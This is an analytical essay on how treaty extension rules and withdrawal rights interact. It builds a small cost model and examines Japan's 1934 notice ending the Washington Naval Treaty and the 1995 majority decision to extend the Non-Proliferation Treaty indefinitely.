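# Extension rules and the right to withdraw: why renewal clauses rarely hold a leading state in a treaty

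## Two ways out of a treaty and when an extension rule matters

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. Many treaties run for a fixed term, and these often contain an extension rule, a clause on how the treaty continues past its end date. Many also contain a withdrawal right, which lets one party leave lawfully without the others' consent. A state may therefore have two lawful ways out of a fixed-term treaty. It can let the treaty lapse, which happens when the term ends and the parties do not extend it, or it can withdraw. An extension rule can prevent lapse but not withdrawal, so how well it keeps a state in a treaty depends on how hard it is to withdraw.

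Both kinds of clause are common. Laurence Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) reports two random samples from the United Nations' treaty collection. In the first, of 146 treaties, two thirds had a finite duration, ranging from 44 per cent of human rights agreements to nearly 80 per cent of economic agreements. In the second, of 142 treaties, 60 per cent had an exit clause, although more than half of the security agreements had none. States use these clauses less often than they include them in treaties. Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of those agreements had any withdrawals.

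### Lapse and withdrawal

A treaty can lapse without any act by the state that wants out. Sir Humphrey Waldock explained in his *Second report on the law of treaties* (1963) that a treaty with an end date ceases automatically once that date has passed. He prepared the report for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the modern rules. The most common terms in his survey were one to twelve years, though some treaties ran for ninety-nine.

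Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is a unilateral act. The government sends the other parties, or the office that keeps the treaty, a letter, usually two or three paragraphs long, that gives the date on which it will leave. Most treaties don't require it to give a reason. If the treaty has only two parties, withdrawal by either ends it for both. If it has more, it normally continues among the rest, and any of the departing state's rivals among them must still comply unless they leave too. A lapse ends the treaty for everyone, so it frees those rivals as well.

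Whichever route a state takes, the rights and obligations that arose while the treaty was in force remain. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that supplies the general rules, releases the parties only from further performance. Some treaties also include a survival clause, which keeps certain obligations in force for years after a state has left. For example, the survival clauses in investment treaties often protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years.

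### The three extension rules

Under unanimous extension, a treaty continues only if every party agrees. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, worked this way. It had a ten-year term and allowed the two governments to agree on one extension of up to five years. They did so in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed (Johnson 2025, *Sealing Pandora's Box*), and moved the end date to 5 February 2026. Under such a rule, any party can veto an extension by doing nothing.

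Under majority extension, a vote of the parties continues the treaty for all of them, including those who voted against. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 with a rule that the parties would decide on its future after 25 years. A state that votes against extension and loses can leave only by withdrawing, if it has the right to. The founders of the World Health Organization also linked majority decisions to exit. They left out the usual withdrawal clause because they wanted universal membership, but, as Waldock notes, they conceded in a declaration that a state could leave if a majority amended the constitution against its wishes.

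Automatic continuation, or rollover, reverses the effect of silence, because the treaty continues unless a party gives notice. The Genocide Convention had a first term of ten years and now continues for successive five-year periods among the parties that have not denounced it at least six months before the current period ends. Waldock quoted the lawyer Émile Giraud's observation that a formula like this regulates when a party may use its right to leave and does not really limit the treaty's life. Waldock agreed in substance but classed such treaties separately because the parties had chosen to write them as a series of terms.

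Automatic continuation can still keep a state in a treaty if it acts too late. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, agreements in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Some allow a party to leave only during a set window, and a government that misses it must stay for another full period. Others allow exit at any time, or at any time after an initial period of five years to several decades.

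### Notice periods and the extraordinary-events clause

The notice period is the time between announcing withdrawal and being legally free of the treaty. The most common length is twelve months, followed by six. During that time the departing state must keep performing the treaty and remains responsible for any breach. Helfer regards this as a deterrent to opportunism, because a government cannot announce its exit and lawfully break the treaty the next day. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect.

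Arms control treaties are the main exception to the practice of leaving without giving reasons. Many contain an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty's text, as printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, already includes the words "if it decides" and a three-month notice period. The NPT kept this text and added two duties. The departing state must notify the United Nations Security Council as well as the other parties, and it must state the events it has in mind.

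The state that wants to leave judges for itself whether such events exist. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, show that the negotiators argued about this. Egypt objected to making withdrawal a matter of "absolute discretionary power" and wanted it to depend on a violation of the treaty or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another. Brazil, by contrast, proposed that a party could leave over circumstances that "may arise". The Soviet Union thought a detailed clause unnecessary because a sovereign state could always leave, while American officials said the Senate would not approve the treaty without one. The compromise first affirms the right to withdraw and then attaches conditions to it. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review and judge a state's grounds for leaving but may not veto the withdrawal.

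Some lawyers give the conditions more weight. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call the NPT right a qualified one, since a party may leave only if it has made the decision that the clause describes. The lawyer Egon Schwelb, quoted in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it must decide in good faith. This requirement rules out a pretext in principle, but it does little in practice unless some body is willing to act on a finding of bad faith. North Korea, the only state to have used the NPT clause, faced no such body. It gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and revived it on 10 January 2003, which left the Security Council a single day to respond. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* records that the Council did nothing. SIPRI, the Stockholm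 International Peace Research Institute, describes the withdrawal as the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement.

### What the law supplies when a treaty is silent

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty as its provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

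Article 56 was a compromise. Waldock had proposed a list that allowed exit on notice from trade treaties, alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, among others, but not from boundary settlements, peace treaties or disarmament treaties. The Commission could not agree on a list and fell back on the parties' intention and the nature of the treaty, which are often unclear. For fixed-term treaties, Waldock drew a simpler inference in his report, that by choosing a period, even a long one, the parties have by implication ruled out any right to leave before it ends.

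Article 62 allows a state to terminate a treaty or withdraw from it because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but the test is severe. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, or use the article to escape a boundary treaty. It must also notify the other parties, which normally have at least three months to object, and if any of them objects, all the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Article 62 differs most in this respect from an extraordinary-events clause, under which no other party has to accept the departing state's account. Russia relied partly on Article 62 when it suspended New START in February 2023. The United States replied that the suspension was illegal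 and that Russia still had to comply. New START had an extraordinary-events clause that Russia could have used to withdraw, but no provision for suspension.

When a treaty gives no right to withdraw, a government that stops complying remains a party and is in breach. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant did not permit withdrawal, partly because the rights in it belong to the people of each country and not to their government. The Secretary-General also concluded that North Korea could not leave, but on the ground that it needed the consent of every other party, and at least Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report to the committee, apparently accepting that it was still a party. Other states have had more success in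 leaving treaties without an exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization. They later returned, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues for the period of their absence.

The absence of a withdrawal right therefore makes leaving a treaty harder but not impossible. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), Helfer wrote that he knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal.

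### A model of when the rule decides

A small model shows precisely how the two exits are related. It does not appear in any of the works cited here, and its numbers are illustrative.

Let *D* be the gain from leaving, which is the benefit a state expects outside the treaty minus the benefit it expects inside, not counting exit costs. Exit costs are all the other burdens of leaving, such as a damaged reputation, retaliation, domestic opposition and lasting obligations. Let *r* be the exit cost of declining to renew and *w* the exit cost of formal withdrawal.

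Under unanimous extension, a state that wants out only has to refuse, so it leaves if *D* is greater than *r*. Under majority extension, if the others vote to continue, it has to withdraw, so it leaves only if *D* is greater than *w*. Automatic continuation also requires a notice. A notice on a scheduled date may cost less than a withdrawal in mid-term, but counting it as *w* gives the extension rule its largest possible effect. It follows that the extension rule changes the outcome only when

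*r* < *D* < *w*.

The state stays under every rule if its gain is below *r*. If its gain exceeds *w*, it is a determined state and leaves under every rule.

Usually *r* is smaller than *w*, because a government that declines to renew has kept its promise for the treaty's full term. It need not send a notice or tell the Security Council that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, and it can often argue that the other side's terms prevented an extension. But if a treaty has many parties and requires unanimity to extend, one refusal ends it for all of them, and the refusing state may attract more anger than if it had quietly left on its own. Then *r* could exceed *w*, and the state would do better to withdraw.

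Suppose *r* is 2, *w* is 5, the state expects to spend ten years outside the treaty, and it times its notice so that both routes end on the same date. *D* is then 1 for a gain of 0.1 a year, 4 for a gain of 0.4, and 40 for a gain of 4.

| Yearly gain | *D* over ten years | Unanimous extension | Majority extension or automatic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.4 | 4 | Leaves by lapse | Stays |
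| 4 | 40 | Leaves by lapse | Leaves by withdrawal |

With these costs, the extension rule affects whether a state leaves only if the state would gain between 0.2 and 0.5 a year by leaving. A state that would gain 4 a year faces an exit cost of 5 instead of 2, but its gains cover the difference in nine months.

The range is much wider if the treaty has no withdrawal right, because *w* is then the cost of breaching the treaty or of getting every other party's consent to leave. If *w* is 30, the extension rule determines the outcome for any yearly gain between 0.2 and 3. A majority vote to extend such a treaty would bind many states that would have left under a withdrawal right, but not the one that gains 4 a year.

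### What notice adds

The table assumes that the state foresaw its wish to leave. If the wish arises suddenly, the notice period adds a delay. A government that discovers a reason to leave one month before the end date is free in a month under unanimous extension. If it has to give twelve months' notice, it waits eleven months longer and, at 4 a year, forgoes about 3.7 of its 40. That loss is real but far too small to change the decision.

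Delay matters far more when the advantage is brief. If the same state expected its lead to last only two years beyond the end date, leaving on time would be worth 8, more than the 5 it would lose by withdrawing. After an eleven-month wait, the remaining gain would be about 4.3, so the state would stay. A notice period can thus keep a state in the treaty when it would otherwise withdraw, provided the state did not foresee the need to leave and its advantage is brief.

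Early in a term, by contrast, withdrawal is the faster exit. A state with four years to run and a six-month notice period can leave three and a half years sooner by withdrawing than by waiting for the treaty to lapse. But withdrawing means an extra loss of 3. If being out of the treaty is worth 0.4 a year, the state would gain only 1.4 by leaving early, so it waits. At 4 a year it would gain 14, so it withdraws at once, before the extension rule can apply.

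The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change shows how long leaving a treaty can take. President Donald Trump announced it on 1 June 2017. Under the agreement, no party could give notice in the first three years, and notice then took at least another twelve months to take effect. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, three years and five months after the announcement. Trump lost the election held the day before, and the United States rejoined the agreement 107 days after leaving.

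### Why leading states often have much to gain

Here, a leading state is the party with the best prospects outside the treaty, usually the strongest in the field the treaty regulates. The political scientist Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), gives a reason to expect such states to fall in the bottom row of the table. He defines power by outside options, meaning what a state can obtain without the cooperation of the others. He argues that states with attractive outside options cannot commit themselves to disadvantageous rules when their preferences are intense. They may sincerely promise to comply, but everyone can see that when the stakes are high enough, leaving or ignoring the rule will serve them better, so other states cannot fully rely on the promise.

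Stone writes about international organizations, chiefly the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the European Union. He uses the argument to explain why these bodies give their strongest members informal influence beyond their formal votes. He does not discuss renewal clauses, so applying the argument to treaties is an inference. It is a short one, because a good outside option makes *D* large and an intense preference makes it larger still.

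Both conditions have to hold. A leading state may value a treaty because it freezes the lead, in which case *D* is small or negative. Stone also thinks that attractive unilateral options are rare. In 2011, he saw only the United States as having them, though the members of the European Union could credibly threaten to leave when they acted together. He also holds that a powerful state that abuses its position damages the legitimacy of institutions it needs. That damage is one of the exit costs, and it can be large for a state with many other agreements to protect.

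Strong states also influence *w* before they sign. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state expecting to grow more powerful gives something up when it accepts high exit costs, so it will often ask for a larger share of the benefits, or for a withdrawal clause or an end date. If he is right, the states most likely to have a large *D* later also negotiate for a low *w* at the start. The American insistence on an exit clause in the NPT fits this pattern, but investment treaties fit it less well. Huikuri and Shim find that democracies that export capital, which have the stronger bargaining position in these treaties, accept stricter exit clauses when the partner is an autocracy, because they want to bind the partner and the clause binds both sides.

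### The case for defaults and deadlines

The model's most doubtful assumption is that *D* does not depend on the extension rule. A government contains people with different and changing aims, and the legal default may affect which of those aims are voiced. Under automatic continuation, an opponent of the treaty has to get the question onto a crowded agenda and persuade ministers to act. If the treaty has an end date and extension requires unanimity, its supporters have to do that work, and the approaching deadline gives every critic an occasion to ask for something better. Two governments with the same interests could therefore come to want different things because only one of them had to make a decision.

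Some evidence supports this. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign new environmental treaties whose withdrawal clauses resemble those they already know, which suggests that experience with a legal form affects what governments are willing to accept. But this finding concerns joining treaties, not leaving them. Huikuri and Shim cite research showing that the public generally disapproves of breaking international law, so a clause that determines whether an exit is lawful can alter the domestic politics of leaving. In their view, exit clauses matter because unlawful exits harm the states that make them and because the clauses govern the timing of exits, not necessarily because easy clauses lead to more exits.

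Much of this fits into the model as a higher *w* or a longer delay, but a change of mind during the wait does not. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, faced a challenge in its own courts, and revoked the notice in March 2017 before it took effect. In the American case, the Paris Agreement's clauses made leaving slow but not burdensome, and by the time the exit took effect the voters had chosen a president who had promised to reverse it. *D* was negative for that new government. A rule that delays exit may therefore hold a state in a treaty when only one leader or party wants to leave, even if that leader would willingly have accepted the full burden of leaving.

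It would do much less against a wish that successive governments share, because a change of leadership would not change *D*. The objection would be strongest if some leading state had expected a large and lasting gain from leaving but stayed because its treaty had rolled over or its rivals had outvoted it.

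## Automatic continuation in the Washington Naval Treaty and Japan's exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and was to continue automatically unless one of them gave notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, on the earliest date its text allowed, so automatic continuation did not prolong it. Japan was determined to leave but was not the leading state, so the case is only partial evidence of how a leading state would behave.

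### The 1922 bargain

The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) limited the total tonnage of each power's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches, and the powers could start building almost none before November 1931.

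Japan's negotiators at first refused the ratio. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, their strategists doubted that a fleet of that size could win the Pacific battle that both Japanese and American war plans expected. In return for accepting the ratio, the navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, demanded a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in the Pacific islands, which would leave an advancing American fleet with nowhere nearby to resupply. The other two powers accepted a modified version. Kato also had a financial reason to settle. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), Japan could not afford the fleet he had planned, and he wanted to scrap the plan.

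### How Article XXIII worked

Under Article XXIII, the treaty would stay in force until at least 31 December 1936, and no power could end it earlier on its own. If any power gave notice at least two years before that date, the treaty would end on that date. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a power gave notice. In either case, one power's notice would end the treaty for all five. The notice took effect on the day the American government received it, and the five powers then had to meet in conference within a year.

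A power that missed the first deadline for notice could still leave with little delay. Notice on 1 March 1935 would have ended the treaty on 1 March 1937, only two months after the earliest possible date. This rule was much looser than the exit windows in some investment treaties.

The treaty had no clause that let one power withdraw while the others stayed bound. A power that thought its security had changed could call a conference under Article XXI, but any amendment needed the others' agreement. Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. Otherwise, a power could leave only by terminating the whole treaty, which also released its rivals from their obligations.

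*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a survey of precedents for an AI agreement, misdescribes this clause. Finke writes that a party could give notice only after about fourteen years and that Japan did so at the end of a "24-year period". On that reading, Japan could not have been free before 1938. In fact, Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after signing and was free in less than fifteen. The mistake matters because Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outside state could catch up. The treaty lasted its full first term, when no party could leave early, but it failed as soon as any power could end it.

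### The fight over the ratio in Japan

Opposition to the limits grew inside the Japanese navy during the 1920s. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace a struggle between Navy Ministry leaders, who supported arms limitation, and war planners on the Naval General Staff, who opposed it. The struggle reached a crisis over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to cruisers and smaller warships and postponed the construction of new battleships for another five years.

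The government's opponents accused it of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. But according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi had the support of senior statesmen and public opinion, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. Four years later the navy asked for a drastic revision of the whole system, and this time the government gave way.

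Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the navy was doing its job by opposing limits it thought dangerous. He blames the political system, which had given the navy undue influence since the late nineteenth century, so that the government did not put diplomacy first, as it should have. In a later book, he adds that the navy convinced policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile. If he is right, the treaty became unacceptable to Japan largely because the government adopted the navy's view of the treaty's disadvantages, which no extension rule could have prevented.

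Article XXIII may even have helped the Japanese navy by giving the treaty's critics a deadline. The treaty continued by default, but any government that wanted to leave at the end of 1936 had to decide by the end of 1934.

### The notice of December 1934

American officials expected the notice. The World War II Multimedia Database records that the naval attaché in Tokyo, Fred Rogers, predicted on 7 September 1934 that Japan would denounce the treaty by the end of the year. On 25 September the foreign minister, Koki Hirota, told the American chargé d'affaires that the treaty should be allowed to expire in 1936. Hirota added that Japan had no intention of building a navy equal to the British or American one, according to *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*.

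Under Article XXIII, the treaty would continue until a government ended it. Japan tried to share the responsibility by asking the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. When Japan's ambassador in Washington delivered the notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline, he explained that his government had been "constrained to act singly". His note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, also denied any intention to enlarge the navy and promised to seek a fairer agreement. Japan's request for joint notice suggests that it saw some disadvantage in acting alone, though clearly not enough to stop it. A rule of unanimous extension would have spared Japan that disadvantage. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported that naval authorities in Tokyo joyfully sent word of the decision by wireless to squadrons and bases.

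The American response was mild. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret but acknowledged that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". He treated a notice of termination as if it were a refusal to renew. The day before, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, the chief American delegate, Norman Davis, had advised Hull against "tying a can on Japan" for exercising a legal right. Davis thought Japan's real offence was violating the Nine-Power Treaty, another 1922 agreement, which concerned China.

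Japan still took most of the blame. The State Department later published its records of the episode under the heading "Abandonment by Japan of cooperation with other powers" (Office of the Historian, *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*). By then the two countries had far larger grievances, so it is hard to say how much blame Japan would have received for the notice alone.

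### The failed talks and a second treaty with a different rule

The conference required by Article XXIII opened in London on 9 December 1935, three weeks before the one-year deadline. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single maximum tonnage for every navy. *Japan to Act*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that Japan's ambassador in Washington had said Japan would discard half its fleet if the United States and Britain accepted this limit. Davis (1936) rejected the proposal on 15 January, and Japan left the conference. *Japan Withdraws*, also in Papers Past, reports that a Japanese spokesman blamed the "adamant opposition" of the other delegations.

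Japan was not the only obstacle to new limits on total tonnage. At the conference, only Britain and the United States were willing to continue the existing limits and ratios, according to American testimony to the Senate reproduced by the online library ibiblio. In March 1936 those two and France signed a replacement treaty that restricted the size and guns of individual ships but set no ratio between the fleets. It was to run until the end of 1942, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand.

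Unlike the Washington Treaty, the 1930 London treaty did not extend its limits automatically. Its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound the United States, Britain and Japan until 31 December 1936, and the parties had only to meet in 1935 to frame a successor, as the copy of Article 23 in the National Library of New Zealand shows. The limits lapsed without any notice on the same day that Japan's letter ended the Washington Treaty, so Japan was free of both treaties' limits on the same day despite their different extension rules. The two endings are not independent evidence, however, because the governments negotiated over both treaties together.

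### Preparing to race before the limits ended

By the time Japan gave notice, its navy was already designing ships that the treaty prohibited. The fullest account here is *Yamato class genesis* (2018), a specialist website's history of the battleship *Yamato*, which draws on the papers of the naval architect Yuzuru Hiraga. The table lists its dates alongside those of the diplomatic events.

| Date | Diplomacy | Battleship programme |
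|---|---|---|
| April 1934 | | Work begins on 46 cm (18.1-inch) and 51 cm guns |
| July 1934 | | A designer sketches ships of 50,000 and 67,000 tons |
| October 1934 | American and Japanese delegations begin talks in London | The Naval General Staff orders a design with at least eight 46 cm guns |
| December 1934 | Japan gives notice | |
| March 1935 | | Designers complete the first official plan |
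| January 1936 | Japan leaves the London conference | |
| December 1936 | The limits end | |
| November 1937 | | The shipyard lays *Yamato*'s keel |

None of the design work broke the treaty, which restricted the ships a power could build or acquire and the guns those ships could carry. A power could still design a ship of 67,000 tons. The Japanese navy could also test components on vessels that the battleship limits did not cover. In 1933 it built a submarine tender, the *Taigei*, partly to test large diesel engines, and found that they produced only about half the power it had hoped for.

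Some ships complied with the limits when built but could exceed them after a refit. *Yamato class genesis* describes the *Mogami*-class cruisers, whose designer gave them 6-inch guns but planned for the navy to replace these with 8-inch guns, which it did before the war.

The same designer, Kikuo Fujimoto, had a similar plan for battleships. He reasoned that the locks of the Panama Canal limited the size of American battleships, so Japan could build bigger ones and beat them ship for ship. He expected the Americans to match Japan's 18-inch guns by 1941 and wanted mountings that could later take 20-inch guns, to keep Japan ahead for ten years.

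This lead depended on rivals responding late, but two years' notice gave them time to respond, so the navy kept the gun secret. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the navy always called the 46 cm gun a "special type" of 40 cm gun, which was close to the treaty's limit. American photo interpreters did not work out the true size until February 1944.

The notice period probably did not delay *Yamato*. The shipyard laid the keel ten months after the limits ended and about three years after the order for an official design, so the designers seem to have needed the time anyway. They might have worked faster if the treaty had ended sooner, but the two years of notice were mostly useful to Japan. Finke foresees the same problem with a fixed-term AI agreement, since developers who are confident it will not be renewed could spend its last years preparing.

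### What the other powers did with the warning

Japan's rivals knew from its notice when the limits would end, but not what Japan would build. A newspaper report of February 1936 came close, predicting that Japan would secretly start building the world's biggest battleship, of 45,000 tons, at the end of the year. British officials doubted it. According to *World's Biggest Warship for Japan* in Papers Past, they still expected Japan to observe at least part of a new agreement, and the belief persisted that Japan could not afford a gigantic programme.

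Britain kept seeking a lower limit on battleship guns, and the replacement treaty set it at 14 inches on condition that Japan agreed. A telegram published by the State Department shows Britain preparing in 1937 to ask Japan to agree, more than two years after the Japanese navy had ordered a design with 18.1-inch guns. Japan refused, and the limit went back to 16 inches.

The existing limits loosened in the last months of the notice period. On 15 July 1936, as Time reported, Britain responded to German rearmament by invoking the "escalator clause" of the 1930 treaty, which let a party exceed its limits after notifying the others. Japan replied by enlarging its submarine fleet beyond those of Britain and the United States. Both acts were lawful, but they left the powers less restricted than they had originally agreed to be.

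The most serious response to Japan's exit would be American shipbuilding. In January 1936 the naval journalist Hector Bywater judged that Japan's departure from the conference had made the completion of the American building programme inevitable. He thought the programme would give the United States the world's greatest navy by 1942. His article, *The Withdrawal* in Papers Past, also raised the possibility of new American bases in the Pacific. The freeze on fortifications that Kato had won in 1922 ended with the treaty, so Japan lost one of its main gains by leaving.

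### What carries over to a leading state

Japan left even though its rivals could outbuild it. The National Interest's *71,000 Tons of Total Terror* argues that Japan barely had the industrial capacity for its first *Yamato*-class ships, while Britain alone could build faster. A clause that frees all parties at once should deter a weaker builder more than a leader, which can expect to win the arms race that follows. Since the clause did not keep Japan in the treaty, it would be unlikely to keep a leading state that wanted to leave just as much. Article XXIII gave every power the same right to end the treaty, and the others could not veto that decision.

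Japan's reasons for wanting to leave are a poorer guide to what leading states want. The ratio placed Japan permanently below two other navies, and the Japanese navy considered this dangerous. The United States and Britain, the leading naval powers, had the opposite interest and tried to preserve the ratio to the end. Their conduct is consistent with leaders valuing a treaty because it freezes their lead, and gives no reason to think that leaders generally want to escape such limits.

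The effect of two years' notice also depends on the technology. A battleship took about three years to design and several more to build, so Japan could wait out the notice period without losing much. The same clause would hurt a leader with a brief advantage far more, unless it could prepare in secret while it waited.

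## The 1995 majority decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT allowed a majority of its parties to extend the treaty for all of them, whereas any one of the five naval powers could end the Washington Treaty for all five. In May 1995 the NPT's parties extended it indefinitely, although many governments had argued for a shorter extension, and no government left in protest. This is the strongest evidence that an extension rule can bind states. But the United States and the other nuclear powers wanted the treaty to continue, so the rule was never needed to keep them in it.

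### Why the treaty had a 25-year term

The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the drafts, both wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. As Onderco shows in *Networked Nonproliferation*, American officials expected a review conference every five years to satisfy the critics, but it did not satisfy their European allies. West Germany feared that the treaty would hold back its nuclear industry, and the Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Bunn (1994), an American lawyer who worked on the treaty, also gives a military reason. West Germany and Italy relied on their alliance with the United States instead of building their own bombs, and that alliance was not permanent.

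Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for further terms of the same length. At the end of each term, any government could leave on six months' notice, without giving a reason or informing the Security Council. The treaty would continue among the others.

The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit after the first term. The American and Soviet drafters kept Italy's idea of successive periods but let the parties decide on extension as a group. They set the first period at 25 years, which may reflect the fact that the nuclear age was then barely 25 years old. Germany preferred five to ten years. When Italy tried to restore its exit clause, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sent Italy's foreign minister an angry note saying that the United States had already met all of Italy's demands. The clause stayed out, and Italy voted for the draft.

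In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Barbara Koremenos (2001) treats the NPT's first 25 years as a trial period. She models states that do not know at first how a treaty will divide its gains and learn this by living under it. The greater their uncertainty, the more they benefit from a limited term followed by a renegotiation. Random variation in outcomes makes a trial less useful because it hides how the treaty is performing. In her case study, the NPT's parties were unsure how its gains would be divided and chose a limited term, as the model predicts.

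By 1995 the allies had dropped their opposition. Onderco attributes this partly to American military aid and security guarantees, and partly to a growing distaste for nuclear weapons in Europe. Opposition now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Many of its members thought the five nuclear powers had done too little to keep their Article VI promise to negotiate disarmament.

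### What Articles X.1 and X.2 allowed

Under Article X.2, the conference held after 25 years had to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, not just those voting. With 178 parties in 1995, that meant 90 votes, so abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting no.

The article offered no option to end the treaty at once. A majority that wanted to end it could only choose a short extension and let that run out, which Bunn describes as a form of "group withdrawal". The article also had no rule for what would happen if no proposal won a majority, a problem Iran raised before the conference. Bunn thought the parties might have to suspend the meeting and keep negotiating.

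Article X.1 lets a state withdraw from the treaty at any time, on three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. No extension vote under Article X.2 could remove that right.

### The options in 1995

Several governments wanted a rolling extension, in which one fixed period follows another. In the "green-light" version, each new period would need a majority vote, so the treaty would end if its supporters fell short. In the "red-light" version, each new period would begin unless a majority voted to stop it. The difference is large when abstentions count as votes against, because indifferent states could then keep either side from reaching a majority.

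Bunn recommended the red-light version as a compromise, partly because he read Article X.2 as providing for only one extension conference. If the parties chose a two-year extension in 1995 and planned to vote again, the second vote might be unlawful and the treaty could end in 1997. Under a red-light extension, a later conference would only decide whether to halt renewals that the 1995 conference had already approved.

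The table shows the main proposals. Most of them appear in *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), an account of the conference by the disarmament group ACRONYM.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Earliest end by lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Canada, the United States and most other parties | None |
| Indefinite extension with disarmament recommendations | Mexico | None |
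| 25-year periods that continue unless a majority objects | Indonesia and ten others | 2020 |
| 25-year periods that each need a fresh vote | South Africa, before it changed its position | 2020 |
| One 25-year period, then the same choice again | Venezuela and Kenya | After 2020, if the next conference chose a short final period |
| A single fixed period | Nigeria, which had informally suggested 10 to 15 years | 2005 to 2010 |

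### How the United States gathered a majority

Bunn reported in 1994 that early surveys by Canada and the United States had found about 80 parties in favour of indefinite extension. The United States led the campaign for the remaining votes, together with Britain, France and Russia. They obtained endorsements from bodies such as NATO and the European Union and presented every other option as legally risky. According to ACRONYM, they also pressured non-aligned governments one by one.

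They also made concessions. At every review conference, non-aligned states had demanded a complete ban on nuclear tests, and negotiations on one were under way in Geneva. In January 1995 the United States dropped its demand for a clause that would have let a party leave the test ban after ten years, partly to win support for making the NPT permanent. On 11 April, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances for the NPT's non-nuclear members.

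Some governments changed their positions under pressure. Mexico, which was in a currency crisis, added indefinite extension to its own resolution at a late stage. Adolfo Taylhardat, the Venezuelan ambassador who had devised the plan to repeat the choice after 25 years, resigned in the last week of the conference when his government endorsed indefinite extension. South Africa tried to unite the non-aligned states behind a rolling extension but failed. Meanwhile, the United States and others lobbied it almost weekly, and it switched to supporting indefinite extension less than a month before the conference.

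It is hard to say how many votes the pressure won. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, describe it as sometimes heavy but argue that most states had based their positions on their own security. Some states that already supported indefinite extension resented the repeated lobbying. Rauf had served in the Canadian delegation, which organized the majority, so he had reason to stress persuasion. But the opponents' disunity supports the argument. Non-aligned ministers did not meet in Bandung, Indonesia, until the second week of the conference. When their leaders proposed extending the treaty by 25-year periods, Benin and other African states blocked the plan.

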